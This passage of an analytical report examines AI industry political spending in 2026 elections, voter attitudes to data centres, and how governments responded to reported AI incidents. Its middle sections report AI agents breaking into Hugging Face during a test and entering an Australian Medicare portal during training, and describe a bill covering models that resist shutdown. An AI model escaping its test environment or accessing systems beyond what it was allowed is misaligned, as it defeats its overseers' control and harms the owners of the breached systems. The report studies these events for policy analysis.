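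A group that backs a candidate who is sure to win may be paying for access rather than votes. Access is worth more to opponents of a federal AI law than to its supporters, because opponents only need to stop the bill once. But access does not guarantee agreement. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who went on to support state AI regulations that the group's funders opposed.

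The winners did not necessarily campaign on AI either. In Texas, Leading the Future's Republican arm, American Mission, promoted Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior" in an ad that never explicitly mentioned artificial intelligence, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Gober won his primary, but voters could learn little about his position on AI from that ad, so his win is not evidence of their views on the issue.

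### Alex Bores: $8 million against and $15 million for

The most expensive contest was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, lost it in June 2026. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him.

The pro-regulation side spent nearly twice as much as industry, so this result does not prove that industry money can end a regulator's career. The winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, so voters were not choosing between a supporter and an opponent of regulation. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) quotes one critic who thought that Leading the Future's failure to celebrate showed it knew it had not caused the result. That is weak evidence, since a group facing a backlash has other reasons to keep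 quiet. Without polls from before and after the ads, nobody can say how many votes the ads changed.

The attack may have been meant to influence other politicians. An observer in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) argued that one junior member of Congress would have little effect on AI law, and that the super PACs wanted to send a message to candidates elsewhere. If nine legislators dropped their bills after seeing a tenth attacked, the spending records would show only the tenth legislator's race.

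Industry pressure evidently did not deter some politicians. Illinois's governor signed a frontier law with annual audits the month after Bores lost. Scott Wiener, who wrote both of California's frontier bills, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law, won seats in Congress in November with Public First's help. These politicians were probably among the hardest to deter, though, and any legislators who were deterred from introducing a bill would not appear in the legislative record.

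The primary also cost Leading the Future donations. Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI employees protested. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again. In Callander's theory, an industry's political power depends on public sympathy as well as money, and the network's spending in the primary seems to have reduced that sympathy.

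### Darline Graham: late money in a losing race

Leading the Future and its allies spent more supporting Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, than on any other competitive general election race. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" in ads and won, though Trump had carried the state by 18 points in 2024. Graham received 46.5% of the vote, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*.

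The money did not save her, but that does not show that it hurt her or that the attacks on data centres decided the race. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Building the Future, a new super PAC linked to Leading the Future, joined the race in its final weeks, as the seat increasingly looked at risk, so the spending was at least partly a response to her weakness. Democrats also won Senate races in Texas and Kansas that night, so a national swing could have beaten her without any argument about AI.

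Andrews's technology platform included online protections for children and phone-free schools. Her victory says little about whether South Carolinians want rules on frontier training.

Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated members of Congress on AI policy and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost by the day after the election were AI "boosters". Interpreting that figure requires knowing how many Republican boosters in similar districts won. If boosters held 87% of the vulnerable Republican seats, about 13 of the 15 losers would be boosters even if voters ignored AI.

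### Why the spending figures differ

| Spending | Reported figures | Probable reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| On Bores, by both networks | $21.3 million, or about $23 million | One total comes from federal records, the other from adding rounded figures for each side |
| For Graham | $4.1 million, $4.5 million or $4.8 million | Different cut-off dates and committees |
| Leading the Future, general election | $7.4 million, or about $10 million | The first figure stops on 26 October |
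| AI super PACs, whole campaign | $79 million, or at least $117 million | The first covers 68 congressional seats, while the second adds both networks' overall totals |

The $4.8 million for Graham combines spending by American Mission, which spent more than $2 million, and Building the Future. That figure would be lower if only part of Building the Future's money were attributed to Leading the Future. The largest gap, between $79 million and $117 million, probably includes spending on state races, such as the ads for Donalds, and on general advertising about AI.

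Outsiders can't settle every discrepancy from public records. According to an analysis by The Intercept, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

All these sums are modest for the 2026 elections. Fairshake spent $166 million, and Elon Musk spent more than $445 million, nearly four times as much as both AI networks together. Musk owns an AI developer but has many other political interests, so including his money in the AI total would make it harder to tell what the industry paid for.

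### What the exit polls measured

In an NBC News exit poll, 56% of voters said that data centres, or AI and data centres together, were a "crucial" (23%) or "major" (33%) factor in their vote for Congress. News reports differ on which the question covered. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* says it was about data centres, while The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* says it was about both. If it covered both, a voter angry about electricity bills and a voter afraid of losing control of AI would have given the same answer.

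The figure is far higher than the earlier evidence that few people vote on AI would suggest. But a voter can call any number of issues major factors, and the poll's wording does not show which way AI pushed anyone. The economy was still the top issue for most voters, according to The American Conservative's *Dems Score Stunning Midterm Wins*.

An opinion can have little effect on a vote. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most Republican voters opposed a new data centre in their area but still voted mainly for Republican candidates. The exit polls did not ask voters whom they would have chosen if data centres had not been an issue, so they cannot show how many votes the issue changed.

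Politicians may respond to the 56% anyway. A member of Congress who sees colleagues lose after siding with the industry has reason to be careful, whatever caused their defeat. That caution could weaken the industry more than the election results did, although supporters of a federal law will still need Republican votes in the Senate.

### Is anger at data centres support for rules on training?

Voters had a more direct say on data centres than on AI models. On election day, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centres and sided against the industry on 40 of them, according to The Free Press Journal, though trackers disagree on the exact number. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Only Harwood, North Dakota, sided with the industry, rejecting extra review of industrial projects. Some measures banned or paused construction, while others limited energy use or were only advisory.

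The results somewhat overstate national opposition, because campaigners put measures on the ballot where they expect to win. But opposition is broad elsewhere too. In the NBC poll, 76% of voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reported that the Democrats who took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans also had hard-line positions on data centres in their platforms. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas lost even though he had announced a halt to new permits before the election.

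There is some evidence that this anger extends to AI itself. CBS News found that people who thought AI would do more harm than good opposed local data centres, while those who expected it to help society were more open to them. Two-thirds of voters in the NBC poll expected more harm than help. Some of them may have had no way to vote against AI except by voting against a data centre.

Other evidence suggests that many people have more local concerns. In earlier CBS polling, scepticism about data centres came from their expected effects on the environment and resources. In the Annenberg surveys, opposition to local data centres rose much faster than demand for AI regulation, so the two attitudes are probably distinct.

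A politician can meet demands for rules on data centres without meeting demands for rules on AI training. The Ratepayer Protection Act, a bill in Congress, would make data centre developers pay their own electricity costs. A state could pass a similar law, pause construction and still let companies train any model they liked. A survey could separate the two demands by asking opponents of a local data centre whether they would accept it if the developer paid for the power, and then whether they would still want the models trained there to be tested.

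Limits on data centre construction would probably delay frontier training only slightly. Texas accounts for about a quarter of the data centre capacity due to open in the United States by 2030, and its governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, has promised a moratorium. If developers lost a quarter of their computing power and could not replace it elsewhere, a training run of any given size would come only about two months later, assuming the fivefold annual growth that Epoch AI estimates for frontier training compute. Companies could probably shorten that delay by building in other states, and a Texas moratorium would not require them to test the models they train there.

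## Before and after the incidents of 2026: do shocks move governments?

Shocks give researchers another way to compare governments. If several governments face the same alarming event, the event alone can't explain why one passes a law and another doesn't, so the difference may come from their politics.

The simplest measure subtracts one government's change from another's. If government A is on step 1 of the bindingness scale before the event and on step 3 a year later, while government B stays on step 1, the difference is two steps. A researcher who attributes that difference to how A's politics handled the event has to assume that A and B would have moved alike without it. The assumption fails if A was already preparing a law or if something else happened to A in the same months, and both problems occur in 2026.

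### The incidents and what else was going on

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, an incident it called "unprecedented", according to Politico (2026). Other companies then reported breaches by their own models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* counts four cases from Anthropic, and Meta disclosed a testing incident. In September OpenAI told the Australian government that in June one of its agents had entered a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme.

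Some governments were more exposed to these events than others. Hugging Face is a private company, whereas the Medicare breach hit a government's own system, and that government heard about it three months late.

Other events also complicate the comparison. Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as British prime minister on 20 July, the day before OpenAI's disclosure, so any later change in British policy may reflect the new prime minister rather than the incidents. The United States was in the middle of an election campaign. In November, the Associated Press reports, a security scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive made Congress feel more urgency about AI, though the scandal had nothing to do with rogue agents.

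### What governments did

The table lists the main responses up to early December. The last column gives the step each measure reaches, or would reach if it became law.

| Date in 2026 | Government | Response | Legal status | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 July | US Congress | AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Bill in committee | 4 if passed |
| Late August | European Union | Requests for information to more than 30 companies | Binding, under existing law | 4 already |
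| By 14 September | US president | Rejection of guardrails | Statement | None |
| 29 September | US president | White House accord | Voluntary | 1 |
| 6 October | Australia | Parliamentary hearing | No legal effect | None |
| 12 October | United Kingdom | Promise of amendments to a cybersecurity bill | Not yet law | Still 1 |
| 16 October | China | Registration of AI technology exports | In force | 4 already |
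| 10 November | Australia | Plan for a regulator and mandatory standards | Bill due in 2027 | At least 3 if passed |

Of these governments, only the EU clearly moved up the scale after the first disclosure. It went from step 3 to step 4 on 2 August, when the Commission gained its enforcement powers, but the AI Act had fixed that date two years earlier. The change between June and September is therefore not evidence that the incidents moved the EU. The summer's news may have contributed to the Commission's requests for information, but a regulator with new powers would probably have sent such requests anyway.

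The accord puts the US federal government on step 1. That counts as a move only if the voluntary commitments that companies gave the Biden administration in 2023 no longer had any effect. China's export rule is binding, but it mostly protects Chinese technology. Neither South Korea nor Japan is known to have changed its AI Act in response. No national legislature in the table has passed a frontier AI law since the disclosure in July.

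### An American bill that was ready before the news

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's disclosure. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Ted Lieu's office, presents it as an answer to the Hugging Face breach and to the government's awkward use of export law against Anthropic's models. But the bill's text is time-stamped 13 July, eight days before the disclosure, so the sponsors had already written it when the breach gave them a better argument for it.

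The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give the Secretary of Homeland Security 90 days to write rules that make companies keep the ability to stop a model, cut off its users and shut it down. The rules would cover a company if

- it operates a system whose development took more than $100 million of computing at US cloud prices,
- it offers such technology to others, and
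- it earned at least $500 million from that technology in the previous year.

Companies would have 15 days to report a "covered incident", such as a model resisting shutdown or unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of damage. The Secretary could then order a slowdown or shutdown. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and go to court within 60 days, but asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order. Penalties could reach $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Thirty days of defiance could cost $600 million, 200 times the maximum fine in New York or Illinois.

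It is doubtful that the bill would have covered the breach its sponsors cite. The bill covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses), and OpenAI's agents were taking part in a test when they escaped. The bill says that red-teaming takes place in a controlled environment, so a lawyer could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents got out. But the bill attaches no such condition to "other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast also points out that the bill covers systems offered to third parties, and that the breach involved a model OpenAI had not released. The text is less clear on this point, because its definition of a covered system mentions only the cost of computing.

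The Medicare breach happened during training, so the exclusion for testing may not apply to it. If it doesn't, OpenAI would have had to tell the Department of Homeland Security, but not the Australian government.

By 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, though Lieu wanted a vote before this Congress ends on 3 January. Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven other bills, most of them split from the same June draft as the FRONTIER Act, had cleared the House Science Committee in July but none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

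The next shock may have more effect on Congress because a group of legislators is already organised to act on it. In November, members of both parties launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has more than two dozen members and three co-chairs, including Moran. Lau and colleagues report that the caucus plans to serve as a rapid-response body when an AI system malfunctions, assessing the causes and informing Congress's response.

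### From no guardrails to a voluntary accord

Axios reported in mid-September that President Trump had rejected AI guardrails and said that a strong and smart president was the only guardrail AI needed. About two weeks later, he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia.

The two-page accord sets out four layers of oversight for frontier models: controls on the model during training and deployment, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the company's board. The text reflects the incidents by asking companies to ensure that their models do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways. Audits and controls during training would amount to step 3 if they were compulsory. But the accord creates no legal requirement and, according to Business Standard's *US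 AI accord*, names no common auditor or single testing method. Trump called it morally binding and said that companies should police themselves.

So the president did respond, but he chose the easiest option, a pledge. It let him show concern without burdening an industry he regards as vital, and it could weaken the case for a statute. It could also help a future legislator. The accord says that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, and companies would find it awkward to oppose duties their own executives have signed up to.

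### Australia: a victim with a law already on the way

Australia's National AI Plan of 2025 had relied on existing legislation rather than a separate AI law. *Keep Australians safe*, from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, put major AI incidents under the country's general crisis framework.

The government now promises a regulator with "significant penalties", but part of this shift preceded news of the incidents. On 10 July, before OpenAI had disclosed anything, assistant technology minister Andrew Charlton was already signalling new powers and tougher enforcement, according to *Labor signals stronger approach to AI risks* (2026) by Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament who wanted faster action. Parliament set up its committee on AI in August, a month before the government learned of the Medicare breach.

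The breach did change the committee's work. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that, at the committee's 6 October hearing, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that Australia might never have discovered the intrusion if the company had not emailed about it. OpenAI had learned of the intrusion in August and waited until September to give notice, which no law required it to do.

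OpenAI and Anthropic told the hearing that they would welcome a duty to report. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules* adds that both were waiting for approval of large data centres in Australia, which gave them a reason to be agreeable. A reporting duty also adds little burden for a company that is already searching its logs for such incidents. Their support for it is weak evidence of whether they would accept independent evaluation.

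Six days later, in a letter to Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, the committee went beyond reporting and recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). It also wanted security agencies to get early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia. That condition would be a binding rule on training, but only for companies that chose to train there.

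On 10 November Albanese announced mandatory standards for all frontier AI companies operating in Australia. The companies would have to manage security throughout development and deployment, control serious risks, quickly notify the government of incidents and allow independent evaluation. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the AI Safety Institute would assess the models.

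Albanese went further than his officials had advised. He told reporters that the government's internal review recommended mandatory reporting, but the review's wording, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is only that the government should "consider" it. The review likewise recommended that departments explore a criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm. Albanese did not say whether the June breach would have violated the new rules.

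The breach seems to have made Australia's bill stricter and later. In October the government still said it aimed to introduce a bill on frontier models and data centres by the end of 2026, according to UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*. CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* puts the introduction in 2027. The committee's final report followed with 46 recommendations, but Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) stresses that none of them changes current law. Australia's position on the scale therefore stays the same until the bill passes.

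Britain is the closest comparison to Australia. Both countries have parliamentary governments led by centre-left labour parties, both depend on American technology, and neither has a large domestically owned frontier developer. Yet only Australia has committed to a regulator with penalties. The breach of an Australian government portal probably accounts for part of the difference, since it gave ministers something concrete to explain to voters. But Australia was already edging towards regulation before the breach, while British ministers had been backing away from it. Australia also had a recent history of confronting American technology companies. It has enforced a ban on social media accounts for children under 16 since December 2025, according to Boston 25 News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*.

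### Whether public opinion moved

A shock could also influence governments by changing voters' views. Testing this would require asking similar samples the same question shortly before 21 July and again afterwards, and no published series appears to offer that. The Annenberg survey's second round was conducted in June and July, too early to capture most of the incidents. The Associated Press and the research centre NORC found in September that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing "too fast", but a single poll cannot show a change.

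The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison comes from NBC's polls. Early in 2026, 57% of registered voters took the more pessimistic view of AI, and in November about two-thirds of voters did. However, the polls asked different questions of different populations, and the apparent rise of about ten points also spans an election campaign.

Even two well-matched polls would miss a modest effect. If each sampled 1,000 people and about 60% gave a particular answer, the difference between the polls would have a margin of error of about 4.3 points, so a real shift of three points would be indistinguishable from sampling error. Finding out whether a shift lasted would take at least one more poll months later.

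### What thalidomide had that the 2026 incidents lack

Shocks have sometimes produced strict laws quickly. Thalidomide, a sedative first sold in West Germany in 1957, caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. It never went on general sale in the United States because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, found the evidence of its safety inadequate. Most Americans learned how close the country had come to approving the drug when the *Washington Post* reported her story on 15 July 1962.

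By then, Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry for more than two years, mainly over its prices, and had introduced a bill in 1961. His opponents had gutted it in committee a month before the article appeared. Once the article was published, few politicians wanted to be seen blocking a drug safety law. The Senate passed a strengthened version of the bill in August without a dissenting vote, and President John F. Kennedy signed it on 10 October, 87 days after the article.

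The 1962 Kefauver-Harris Amendments only loosely addressed the thalidomide disaster. Their best-known provision made manufacturers prove that a new drug worked, but the problem with thalidomide was the harm it did, and Frances Kelsey of the FDA had kept it off the US market under the old law. Congress passed the parts of an existing bill that the industry could no longer justify opposing and dropped Kefauver's main proposals for lowering prices. The AI Kill Switch Act also only loosely addresses the breach that made it newsworthy, but the 1962 law shows that this need not stop it from passing.

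Lieu's bill, like Kefauver's, has a finished text and a determined sponsor, but it faces stronger opposition. Kennedy backed the drug law and his party controlled both chambers, whereas Trump prefers self-policing and Republican leaders control the House floor until January. Several AI companies have called for regulation, but they disagree on what it should contain. The harm is also much harder to see. Newspapers in 1962 could print photographs of injured children, while Albanese himself described the direct effects of the Medicare breach as minor. The simulated politicians in Le and colleagues' pilot became likely to adopt a training licence only after something far worse, such as an attack on the power grid.

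People remember thalidomide because it led to a law, so the case can show how a shock becomes legislation but not how often that happens. In Congress, the opposition may weaken because of the election rather than the incidents. If H.R. 9917 does not pass by 3 January, it lapses, and Lieu would have to reintroduce it, this time as a member of the leadership that sets the House's agenda.
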